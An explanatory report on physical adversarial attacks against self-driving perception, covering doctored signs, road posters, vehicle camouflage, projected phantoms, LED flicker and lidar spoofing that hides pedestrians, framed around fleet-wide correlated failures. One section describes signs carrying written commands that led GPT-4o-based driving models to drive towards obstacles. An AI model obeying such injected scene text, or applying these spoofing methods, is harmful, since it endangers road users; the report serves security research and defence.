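# Physical attacks on self-driving car perception and the risk of fleet-wide failure

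## How does a self-driving car see, and what would a fleet-wide failure be?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Perception is the part of that software that identifies objects, signs, lanes and free space from sensor data, and everything the car does next depends on it. Perception can fail by accident, for example in fog, or because someone deliberately causes it to fail. A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the scene, or to the signals reaching a sensor, meant to cause a perception error, such as a sticker on a stop sign or a laser pointed at a moving car.

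Most research on such attacks concerns a single model or a single car. But companies now run thousands of driverless cars, and each company's cars share their software and most of their sensor types. If a doctored sign deceives one car, there is reason to expect it to deceive the others.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a van has broken down in a traffic lane at dusk with its lights off, and a self-driving car is approaching it from behind at 50 km/h. At 60 metres, the car has a little over four seconds before it would hit the van.

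The car's cameras record colour and texture on a flat image. A neural network (a model with millions of numbers that engineers tune on example images) searches the image for objects. For each one it finds, it returns a box, a label and a confidence score, such as "van, 0.8". If the score falls below a threshold, the software drops the detection. Cameras are cheap, and they are the best sensor for reading a sign or telling a red light from a green one. They do badly in poor light, and a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. The software has to infer distance, for instance by comparing images from two lenses set slightly apart, or by combining several cameras' views into an overhead map of the ground.

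Lidar measures that distance directly. It emits infrared laser pulses and times the echoes. Light travels 60 metres and back in 400 nanoseconds, so an echo with that delay puts one point on the van's rear doors. A full sweep of pulses produces a three-dimensional cloud of these points around the car. Lidar works at dusk because it supplies its own light, but it doesn't capture colour and costs more than a camera. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, a 2024 survey by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, explains that rain, snow and fog also degrade its signal.

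Radar sends out radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing wave has moved to a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. Motion also shifts the echo's frequency, and this shift, called the Doppler effect, gives the speed. Radar keeps working in fog and rain, and long-range automotive units reach about 200 metres. Its picture is coarse, so it would register a large object 60 metres away, closing at 50 km/h, but show only a rough outline of it.

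Sensor fusion combines such data into one picture of the surroundings. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of perception attacks, describes two main strategies, which differ in when the data are combined. Early fusion merges the data before any detector runs. The software projects the lidar points onto the camera image, and one network learns from both. This takes a lot of computation and very exact calibration between the sensors. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and compares the results. The software projects the lidar's box for the van onto the camera image and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the ratio is high enough, it treats them as one van.

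Late fusion is more modular, but it needs a rule for when the detectors disagree. If the lidar detector reports a van and the camera detector reports nothing, a rule that brakes on any single report will cause false stops, while a rule that requires both to agree will sometimes miss a van. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can target the logic that resolves these disagreements.

An end-to-end network removes most of the hand-offs. One large model turns sensor data into a driving path or driving commands, and engineers train the whole model at once. Tesla trains such a network on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. The term "end-to-end" describes only how the software is organised, so such a network could also use lidar. Tesla's system is also camera-primary, meaning it relies on cameras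 alone or almost alone. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses cameras and lidar together.

In a conventional system, tracking software links detections across successive frames before treating them as an obstacle. It therefore usually keeps track of a van that goes undetected in a single frame and ignores a phantom that appears only once. Tracking also gives the van's speed, which here is zero, and prediction software estimates where the van will be over the next few seconds. Planning software combines this with the car's own position, which comes from satellite positioning, motion sensors and often a detailed map, and picks a path, either changing lanes or stopping. Control software turns the path into steering and brake commands.

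Khan and colleagues point out that each of these modules depends on the previous one being correct. The planner has no other source of information about what lies ahead, so if perception loses track of the van for long enough, the planner will plan a path into the back of it.

### What makes an attack adversarial, and what makes it physical

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. An ordinary hard case, such as a sign under snow, can also defeat a model, but an adversarial example comes out of an optimisation. Write f for the model, x for the image, y for the correct answer, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker looks for a change δ, within a set S of permitted changes, that solves:

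maximise L( f(x + δ), y ) over all δ in S

Engineers train the model by adjusting it to make the loss small, whereas the attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Without the limits in S, the problem would be trivial, because anyone can defeat a sign detector by painting the whole sign black. In purely digital work, S usually caps the size of the change so that a person looking at the image doesn't notice it.

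An attacker at the roadside can't edit the pixels inside a passing car, so Chi and colleagues define a physical attack as one that manipulates the scene itself, with success depending on how the sensors and the model respond together. The set S becomes whatever the attacker can print, paint, place or shine, and in some studies it must also look innocent to people, like a stain or a traffic cone. The change has to work even though printers lose colour, the sun moves, the sticker goes up slightly crooked, and the angle and distance change in every frame as the car approaches.

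A pattern that works on one photograph may well fail on the next. To deal with this, attackers use a method called expectation over transformation, which Chi and colleagues credit to Athalye and co-workers. It replaces the single image with an average over many viewing conditions t, such as distances, angles and light levels:

maximise the average over t of L( f(t(x, δ)), y ) over all δ in S

Suppose pattern A makes a detector miss a sign in 95% of frames at one distance and 5% at four others, while pattern B makes it miss the sign in 60% of frames at all five. Averaged over the five distances, the miss rate is 23% for A and 60% for B, so the optimisation favours B. B is also more likely to matter on a road, because a tracker can bridge a short gap in detections but not a long one.

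A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object or sign, and an appearing attack makes it report one that isn't there. Attacks on lidar and radar usually use spoofing, which means sending light or radio signals that the sensor registers as genuine echoes. An attack has component-level success if it fools one model tested by itself, such as a sign detector, and system-level success if it changes what the whole vehicle does. The van example shows that the first doesn't guarantee the second, because tracking, fusion and planning all come between a wrong box and a wrong manoeuvre.

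Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its structure and internal numbers, and can calculate which change to the input raises the loss fastest. A black-box attacker lacks this information. Chi and colleagues note that most of the strongest attacks assume white-box access while most commercial driving systems are black boxes, which is a reason for caution about headline success rates. Secrecy is only a partial defence, however, because an attacker can design the attack on an open-source model that does the same job and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. The attacker can also buy the same sensors or the same car. A patient attacker would find it easier to rehearse against a Tesla than against a Waymo robotaxi (driverless taxi), because only the Tesla is on general sale.

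### Failing one after another, or all at once

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would, because they share a cause. For two cars A and B:

P(A and B both fail) > P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten cars fail each day, and more than 20 failures in a day is very rare. If a shared cause instead makes all the cars fail together, the average is still ten a day, but no cars fail on 99 days in 100 and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. Both fleets have the same long-run average failure rate. Over a single month, the second fleet would probably have no failures, even though it is more dangerous if a city has to cope with all the failures at once.

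Correlated failures can happen one at a time, as successive vehicles fail at the same object or place. For example, somebody could alter a speed-limit sign at a junction so that each car in the fleet misreads it as it passes, until someone takes the sign down or changes the software. Such failures can also happen without an attacker. Three Waymo cars entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, California, on separate occasions, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

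In a simultaneous failure, many vehicles fail in the same short period. For example, when a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a city, hundreds of cars reach dark junctions within minutes of each other. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) mentions that Waymo drew criticism for its cars' performance in San Francisco's power cuts of December 2025. A deceptive object affects only the cars that come within range, so a single object will mostly produce serial failures. A simultaneous perception failure requires many objects, or a condition that covers a whole area, such as darkness or a flood.

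Fleets can also stop together for reasons unrelated to perception. In a network fault, the cars lose contact with the operator's servers or staff, but their cameras and lidar keep working. With malicious software, an intruder changes the code, perhaps by breaking into the system that distributes updates, and could in principle reach every car at once. A perception attack, such as a doctored sign, requires no break-in. It leaves the code and the network untouched, so the usual protections against intruders, such as encrypted links and signed updates, don't stop it. Real events can combine these causes. For example, a power cut may disable traffic signals and mobile phone masts at the same time.

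### What happens when perception fails

In a supervised car, the driver is the fallback. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes by itself but needs a driver who watches the road and can take over. Tesla states that the system does not make the car autonomous, according to UA.News' *Tesla* (2026). Drivers may not stay alert enough to catch a sudden error, but their eyes don't share the software's weaknesses.

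A driverless car has no such person on board. When it cannot continue safely, it enters a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping, at the roadside if possible. It may also contact remote assistance staff, who can tell it, for example, whether a lane is really closed, but do not steer it directly. Both fallbacks depend on the software detecting that something is wrong. A car that misses the van and registers no uncertainty will not stop or request help. Both fallbacks also work better for isolated problems than for shared ones. If 300 cars stop, they can block a district even if each stops safely, and their requests all reach a limited number of staff at once.

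The slower remedy is an over-the-air update, in which the operator sends new software to vehicles wirelessly. This can still be very quick. After an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, all 3,791 vehicles in the later recall had an interim update by the end of that day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). US regulators estimated that 100% of those vehicles had the defect, as one would expect with shared software. But the same-day measures restricted driving in bad weather and changed the cars' maps, which is easier than training the cars to do something new.

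Another Waymo fault took much longer to fix. On 8 May a car that a police officer had waved to a stop stopped detecting the officer, rolled forward and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the rollout of the fix began in mid-September and reached the last cars in early November, about six months after the crash. A wireless update that contains a new flaw also spreads just as widely as a repair.

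### How large the fleets are

Waymo has the clearest count of driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put its fleet at 4,488 in late November 2026, all of them under recall. The company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). A reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 now looks out of reach. For an attack that depends on an object in the street, the local number matters more than the national one. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates from September of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

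The fleet size of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu and the largest in China, is harder to estimate. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported 30 cities and about 34 million kilometres driven in three months, but not the number of vehicles. If each car covered between 200 and 300 kilometres a day (an illustrative guess), the service would need roughly 1,200 to 1,900 cars. Not all of them would be driverless. In an August statement on its Dubai service, Baidu (2026) reported over 240 million fully driverless kilometres out of a total of over 350 million. When testing began in London, Baidu (2026) said that its test cars there carry safety operators.

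Tesla had 1,556 robotaxis on the Texas state register on 25 November, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. Of these, 822 were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. In late May it had 42 robotaxis on the register. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) notes that the register shows how many cars a company may run, not how many are carrying riders. The register also leaves out Tesla's driverless service in Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety monitor still rides in each car. Mileage suggests a much smaller operation than the register does. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

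Tesla's supervised fleet is far larger than Waymo's, and a human driver is responsible for every car. ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l’utile crolla del 43%* (2026) gives 1.74 million active paying users of FSD, nearly 390 times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet. That figure includes monthly subscriptions and one-time purchases but no free trials. Even Tesla's own cars do not all share the same hardware. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) reports that Tesla has told owners with its older HW3 computer that their cars cannot run the unsupervised version.

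## How can the road scene be altered to deceive a car's cameras?

A car's software must identify what is on the road from appearance alone, because a camera can't distinguish ink from shadow or a projected pedestrian from a real one. Anyone who can alter a sign, the road surface, another vehicle or the lighting therefore has some influence over what the software detects.

How much a pattern influences a car's perception is harder to establish because the tests differ so much. In a digital test, researchers paste the pattern into existing images. In a simulated test, a virtual car drives past it. In a physical test, they print or project the pattern and point a real camera at it, which may be a phone's rather than a car's.

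### Patterns on signs

Reading a sign takes two steps. A detector finds the sign in the image and draws a box round it, and a classifier decides which sign it is. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked the second step. They stuck black and white stickers, shaped to pass for graffiti, on a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it as a 45 mph speed limit. In simplified form, their optimisation is:

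minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + average over t of L( f(t(x, M·δ)), y* )

Here y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, so the attacker makes the loss small instead of large. M is a mask that confines the change δ to chosen parts of the sign. The first term keeps the change small, λ sets how much that matters, and N penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The average is over different views of the sign, some of which Eykholt and colleagues took from real photographs because artificial distortions can miss effects of real light and distance.

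The researchers had full access to the classifiers, which they had built themselves. The stickers fooled one classifier in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. But that classifier received images already cropped to the sign, and a working car has to find the sign first.

Lu and co-workers replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the same stickers did not deceive the detectors then in common use. Detectors are harder to deceive because they search the whole image, so the pattern has to work at every size and position at which the sign might appear. But Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors.

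Another weakness of stickers across the face of a sign is that people notice them. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the pattern to a thin band round the sign's edge and left the number or arrow clear. Drivers look mainly at the symbol in the middle, but classifiers also depend on edges and texture. In white-box digital tests on Chinese signs, the best success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%.

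Ji and colleagues printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The patterns fooled the classifier used to design them in 78.3% of cases and three other classifiers in 43% to 52%. An A4 sheet is about a third as wide as a 60-centimetre sign, so a photograph from 1.5 metres is equivalent to one taken about four metres from a real sign. Even within this short range, the success rate fell with distance. The researchers also cropped the photographs before classifying them, which skipped the detection step where the original stop-sign stickers had failed. The band round the edge is therefore a promising way to avoid human attention, but nobody has yet shown that it would work on an approaching car.

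An attacker can fool a detector without using a real sign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made posters that detectors identify as traffic signs but most people do not. This is called an appearing attack, and the attacker can put the image anywhere a picture can go, such as a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description. DiffSign steers the model towards images that a detector scores highly as a sign, and away from features that people would recognise as belonging to one, such as the word "STOP".

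Ma and colleagues designed the patterns with full access to one detector, a version of YOLO. They then filmed printed posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away, in sun, under cloud and at night. The detector detected the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. It detected the fake 5 km/h limit in more than 96% of frames in every kind of light, but its detection of the fake stop sign fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night, perhaps because the poster was barely visible to the camera. The stop-sign poster also fooled, to varying degrees, six detectors not used to design it, and other posters caused two production cars to display false signs.

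In a driving simulator, the virtual car stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for patterns from earlier attacks. It stopped for the fake sign because the detector recognised it from 30 metres. The detector recognised one of the older patterns only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's plan. A high success rate per frame is therefore of little use to an attacker if the successful frames all come when the car is already close.

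The posters are not very discreet. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the pattern for a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. A passer-by might well find the poster odd without guessing its purpose.

### Signs that give instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. Such a model can read, so an attacker can use written commands, a much simpler tool than a calculated pattern. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put such commands in the scene and measured how often the model followed them.

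The study assumes an attacker who cannot see the model's internals but can query it and knows its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Knowing the prompt is a generous assumption, although such prompts do leak. The attack searches for sign wording and a visual design that work across a set of images rather than on a single one. Wording mattered more than appearance. In a driving task with OpenAI's GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 66% of the time, and choosing better colours as well raised this to 84%.

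The driving task was digital and used DriveLM, a research system that prompts the model with a series of questions about a scene before choosing an action. On images that the search had not used, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action 82% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 2% when no sign was present. With InternVL, an open model, the rate was 51%, but InternVL gave the same wrong answer 33% of the time without a sign, so much of its apparent vulnerability was poor driving.

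For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues parked one small robot vehicle in front of another, so the correct response was to stop. GPT-4o's answer was to go ahead in 88% of cases with a printed sign on the obstacle, 93% with the sign beside it, and 4% with no sign. In one case, the model's written reasoning included the risk of a collision but used the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. These figures measure the model's answers to separate photographs, not completed drives. In a simulated drone test, where the answers did steer the vehicle, a sign diverted the drone to a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs.

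Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, which would make the attack less obvious to some bystanders. Filtering out all text would be a poor defence, because a car has to respond to a road worker's handwritten sign. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system must instead judge whether an instruction suits the situation. They tested general-purpose models not tuned for driving, and the attack matters only for cars in which a language model substantially influences the manoeuvre.

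### Marks on the road surface

Lane-keeping software has to follow worn, broken and half-covered lines because they are common on real roads. An attacker can exploit this tolerance by adding a few faint dashes to the road, if the software will accept them as the edge of a lane.

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese internet company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, covered several attacks on Tesla's driver-assistance system, including one that created a false lane. An extract posted by Nexa, a research centre in Turin, describes a digital trial in which the team added three tiny squares to a camera image and the vision software recognised them as a lane with high confidence. With stickers on a road, a Model S then moved to the wrong side, according to CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot*. The team had found that the system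 could recognise lanes despite imperfect markings, and Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* links the weakness to this robustness.

The researchers had full administrator control of the Autopilot computer, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, so they knew far more about the system than a passer-by with a roll of tape would. Tesla responded that the researchers had changed the physical environment around the car, for instance by placing tape on the road, and that drivers must step in when Autopilot goes wrong, The Drive reported. But every physical attack changes the car's surroundings, and a driverless car has no driver to step in.

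A longer patch gives finer control than a few stickers, but it raises a problem that signs don't. Once the patch has pulled the car slightly to the left, the camera's next view is different, so the attacker can't optimise for each frame separately and has to account for how the car moves in response to its own errors. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, tackled this with patches designed to look like dirt on the road. In preliminary tests, the lane-keeping system left its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds.

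Their fuller study, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), tested a production lane-centring system on 80 scenarios taken from recordings of real driving. To measure the danger, the researchers ran the driving software in a simulator and injected the recorded effects of the attack into a real vehicle. In the scenarios used for these two tests, the attack caused a collision every time, even with automatic emergency braking. But the real vehicle did not drive over a dirty patch on a public road, so the 100% collision rate is weaker evidence for a complete physical attack than it may seem.

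More recent work uses the road surface to create false obstacles instead of false lanes. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a paper by Wang, He and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference, presents car-sized posters that lie flat on the road, look like tarmac and make a camera-based detector report a vehicle. The detector has no depth measurements, so it infers solid objects from visual cues, which a printed sheet can supply. Even a flat photograph of an ordinary vehicle, used as a comparison, made one detector report a nonexistent vehicle in 45% of attempts, though another did so in only 6%.

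The researchers had full access to the detectors. In digital tests on six of them, their posters created a ghost within two metres of the intended spot in 37% to 63% of attempts. These rates include detections with confidence scores as low as 0.1, so a car that ignored such weak detections would report fewer ghosts. The best results also required tailoring each poster to the scene. On one detector, tailored posters succeeded in 62.6% of attempts, compared with 23.4% for untailored ones.

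Wang and colleagues then printed a poster and filmed it with their own camera rig, using a detector trained for that camera. The attack worked in 49.4% of cases in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Across all five conditions tested, it worked in 500 of 1,378 cases, or 36%. The digital tests placed posters seven to ten metres from the car, and at 50 km/h a car covers ten metres in 0.7 seconds. That leaves little time for tracking software to register the ghost as an obstacle. If the car does brake, the main danger is probably to whoever is following it.

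Posters that look like tarmac fool detectors less often than conspicuous ones. An earlier poster with a conspicuous abstract pattern succeeded in 91% of digital attempts on one of the detectors. But when Wang and colleagues retrained the detectors on examples of each attack, the conspicuous poster's success rate fell below 2%, while the tarmac-style posters still succeeded about 20% of the time. The older method produces a single poster, which a detector can learn to ignore, whereas the newer method can produce any number of different ones.

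### Patterns on other vehicles

An attacker can put a pattern on a vehicle so that the attack moves with it. Most such patterns are meant to hide the vehicle from a self-driving car that is following it or turning across its path. They tend to be large and garish because they have to outweigh strong visual evidence of a vehicle, such as wheels, windows and a familiar outline.

Attackers who don't know which detector they will face can design one patch against several. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch against two detectors to which they had full access, adjusting the weight given to each during the process so that the patch didn't become specialised to one. They then tested it on a third detector, SSD. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when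 a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On a standard collection of everyday images, SSD scored 56.9 when plain grey patches covered part of each object and 32.1 with the adversarial patches. The grey patches served as a control, because covering part of an object with any colour makes it harder to detect.

A drop of 25 points on an unfamiliar detector is substantial, but it comes from a digital test on only one such detector. Zhu and colleagues also placed patches on trucks in a driving simulator and on printed sheets in real scenes. They show example pictures of both but give no success rate, so their claim that the patches work consistently in the physical world remains untested.

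A patch also covers only part of a vehicle, and a car with cameras on every side may be looking at another part. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes camouflage that covers the whole vehicle. It targets software that merges several cameras' views into a bird's-eye-view map and looks for vehicles there. Earlier attacks mostly tried to lower a detector's final confidence scores, but this one targets the map itself. Lyu and colleagues rendered each simulated scene with and without the target vehicle, compared the two maps, and adjusted the paintwork to shrink the difference. If they could remove the difference completely, the map would look as though the vehicle were absent, and any software that relied on the map would make the same error.

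Researchers designed a camouflage in simulation, with full access to the internals of one model, BEVFormer, and then stuck a printed version on a full-size Audi. They photographed the car from 150 combinations of angle and distance. The camouflage removed an average of 51.18% of the detections that the same car produced in its normal paint, when tested on models whose internals the attack had not used.

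This is the most realistic physical test of a hiding attack among the recent studies because it used a real car and several cameras. Two details make the result look less dramatic. The unfamiliar detectors were other versions of BEVFormer, closely related to the model the attackers had studied. A detection also counted only if the predicted box and the real one overlapped by at least half of their combined area, so some of the "missing" Audis may have been cars that the software detected but placed slightly wrong. A planner might still have avoided them.

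### Projected images and flickering light

An attacker can project a picture onto a road or wall without touching it. In 2020 Nassi and co-workers showed that such "phantoms", including a projected pedestrian and road signs flashed briefly on a digital billboard, could trigger commercial driver-assistance systems. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, because the phantom is a picture of something the software looks for. Phantoms exploit the same lack of depth information that lets a flat photograph of a vehicle pass for a real one.

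Other researchers have projected calculated patterns onto real signs to make the software misread them. Ji and colleagues list versions that use projectors, lasers, neon light and reflected light. All of them have to stand out against the light already in the scene, so a projection that is vivid at night may wash out completely in sunshine. A cruder method is to aim strong light straight at a camera, which saturates the pixels and erases the detail in that part of the image.

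Flickering light can be subtler. Most digital cameras read out an image one row of pixels at a time, so if a lamp switches on and off during the readout, the rows recorded while it is on come out brighter than the rest. For example, if the lamp flashes five times while the camera reads one frame, the image will contain five bright bands, although a person standing there sees only steady light.

*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack that uses an LED in this way to lay coloured stripes across a sign in the camera's image. Keeping the stripes on the sign is difficult because they drift through the image unless the LED is synchronised with the camera, and because the sign grows and shifts as the car approaches. The attacker therefore needs to know how that camera operates and to keep estimating where the sign is in its view.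 This is far more information than a sticker attack requires, and the need for it probably limits the LED attack to one car at a time.

Tampering with the camera itself avoids the timing problem. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera, so the attacker doesn't need to alter each object in the scene. But the attacker would have to put a sticker on every car, so the method is poorly suited to attacking a fleet.

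### How long an attack lasts

A printed pattern needs no power or operator. It keeps working until someone removes it or the weather ruins it, and it may still work after moderate damage. The tarmac-style poster in Wang and colleagues' tests still worked in 40% of cases when wrinkled and in 44% when partly covered. But as Ji and colleagues point out, the attacker has to put the pattern in place in advance, and it then stays in view of everyone who uses the road.

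Projected light can deceive a car's cameras from a distance and leaves no residue, but it lasts only as long as the equipment runs. Ji and colleagues note that the equipment is expensive and that the attack needs suitable lighting.

Printed objects are more likely than projected light to cause a serial failure because they can stay in place longer. If 200 cars from one fleet passed a junction each day, evenly spread over 24 hours, a sticker left up for a week would have 1,400 chances to deceive one of them, while a projector run for ten minutes would have one or two. Light suits someone who wants to affect a particular car at a particular moment, and it leaves less evidence. Investigators can photograph a sticker and test it against the software, but the only trace of a projection may be in the car's own camera footage.

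An electronic display can run for hours without an operator. Burbano and colleagues describe an attacker who shows a written command on a removable screen and deletes the command afterwards.

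## How can lidar and radar be deceived?

Lidar and radar use echoes to measure distance, so an attacker can deceive them by supplying a false echo. A flat poster that looks like a car to a camera gives them only the measurements of a flat surface.

### How a false echo moves or erases a point

A lidar pulse travels to an object and back at the speed of light, c, which is about 300 million metres per second. If the echo arrives after a time t, the distance to the object is:

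d = c × t / 2

A lidar echo that arrives 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) after the pulse was sent comes from an object about 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse reaches the receiver after 100 nanoseconds and the lidar registers it as the echo, the point appears 15 metres away instead. Even a 10-nanosecond error moves a point by 1.5 metres.

The simplest attack, first shown in 2015, records the lidar's pulse and sends it back. Its main limit is that the false object never appears nearer than the attacker's equipment, because the copy can't leave until the original pulse has arrived there (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*). To make the object appear nearer, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire and send a pulse before the lidar's own pulse arrives. This is possible with older lidars because they fire in a fixed rhythm.

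False echoes can also erase real points. Many rotating lidars keep only the strongest echo from each pulse by default, so a bright enough false echo replaces the real one. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes how an attacker can make the false points disappear too, by placing them very close to the sensor. Lidars and driving software discard points there because the measurements are unreliable and may come from the car's own roof. Once the false points are discarded, no points remain where a pedestrian was detected. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) notes that a lidar treats a missing return as the absence of an object.

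A cruder method, which requires no prediction, is to flood the lidar with so many pulses that a false one arrives during almost every measurement. The real points jump to random distances or vanish, and the pedestrian's outline breaks up.

### Random timing and coded pulses

Manufacturers have added features to many newer lidars to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. These features also make it harder for attackers to place false echoes.

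One such feature is timing randomisation, which varies the interval between pulses. If the attacker mispredicts a pulse's timing by Δt, the false point lands c × Δt / 2 from its intended position, where c is the speed of light. With errors of up to 100 nanoseconds (an illustrative figure), points meant to form the back of a car would scatter by up to 15 metres in either direction.

Sato and colleagues tried to inject false points into seven lidars. The oldest, the Velodyne VLP-16, has fixed timing, and their equipment injected more than 6,000 points into it in chosen shapes, such as a car or a person. A nearby car produces about 2,000 points, so this is enough to reproduce a car's full shape. Earlier attacks had mostly managed about 200 points, so attackers had to exploit quirks in the detection network to get a small cluster detected as a vehicle.

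But this failed on the other six lidars. Another old model fires two lasers at once, so every false point came with a second one at the same distance. The five newer models all had random timing or coded pulses. Some false points still appeared at random positions, with 19,182 on the Livox Horizon and 28 on the Ouster OS1-32, although both randomise their timing. Knowing that a lidar has random timing therefore gives a buyer little idea of how well it blocks false points.

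Pulse coding, also called fingerprinting, lets the lidar check that an echo is its own. Manufacturers don't publish the details. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) measured two production lidar models and found that each sends pulses in pairs, with a gap that changes from pair to pair. An echo with the wrong gap fails the check.

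Unlike random timing, coding gives some protection against flooding, because a stray pulse rarely has a partner at the right interval. In the seven-lidar tests, false points got through only 2.1% of the time on the coded lidar, the Hesai XT32. If the attacker's pulses come quickly enough, some pair will match by chance, but a laser that fires very rapidly gets hot and loses power. In the 2025 study, the attack laser avoided this problem by firing at the highest rate only while the lidar was scanning the object to be hidden. In indoor tests, this removed 96% of the points in the target area on the XT32 and all of them on another coded model, the Hesai AT128.

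### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Cao and colleagues ran one of the first removal tests on a moving vehicle. A camera-based tracking system aimed a small infrared laser on a motorised mount at a VLP-16 lidar on the car's roof. The car drove towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h from five metres away. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of cases and every point in 83.6%. In a separate test with a stationary lidar, a pedestrian walking in front of it disappeared completely from the lidar's data.

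The attack weakened in daylight and with distance, up to the ten-metre maximum that Cao and colleagues tested. Sato and colleagues suspect that a poorly focused beam was the cause. With better optics, they could still inject more than 6,500 points in daylight at ten metres.

Aiming is the harder problem at road speed. At 100 metres, an error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres, and a lidar is far smaller than that. Earlier work used a camera that tracked the lidar by its shape. When Sato and colleagues tested this approach, it worked at five metres and failed at ten. Their own system tracked the infrared light that every lidar has to emit, and could aim at a car from 110 metres.

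The researchers tested the attack on a private road, with a person standing two metres to the side of the driving lane and the attack equipment ten metres beyond. A car with a roof-mounted lidar approached at up to 60 km/h. The table gives the percentage of the time that the detection software missed the person during the attack at 60 km/h, and the percentage with no attack. The Livox Horizon lidar uses random timing, and the Hesai AT128 lidar uses coded pulses.

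| Distance to person | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

With the Horizon lidar, the software detected the person every time between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack, but almost never between 20 and 40 metres during the attack. The researchers put the braking distance from 60 km/h at 20 metres, not counting reaction time, so a car relying on this lidar alone would probably have detected the person too late.

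The AT128 result is much weaker than 100% success beyond 40 metres suggests. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the person half the time with or without an attack. A car that first detected the person at 30 metres would have about 0.6 seconds to start braking, which is tight but possible for software. The researchers attribute the drop in success at close range mainly to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light, and they expect better equipment or software to fix it. This detector was also a poor test of the coding because it missed the person so often without an attack.

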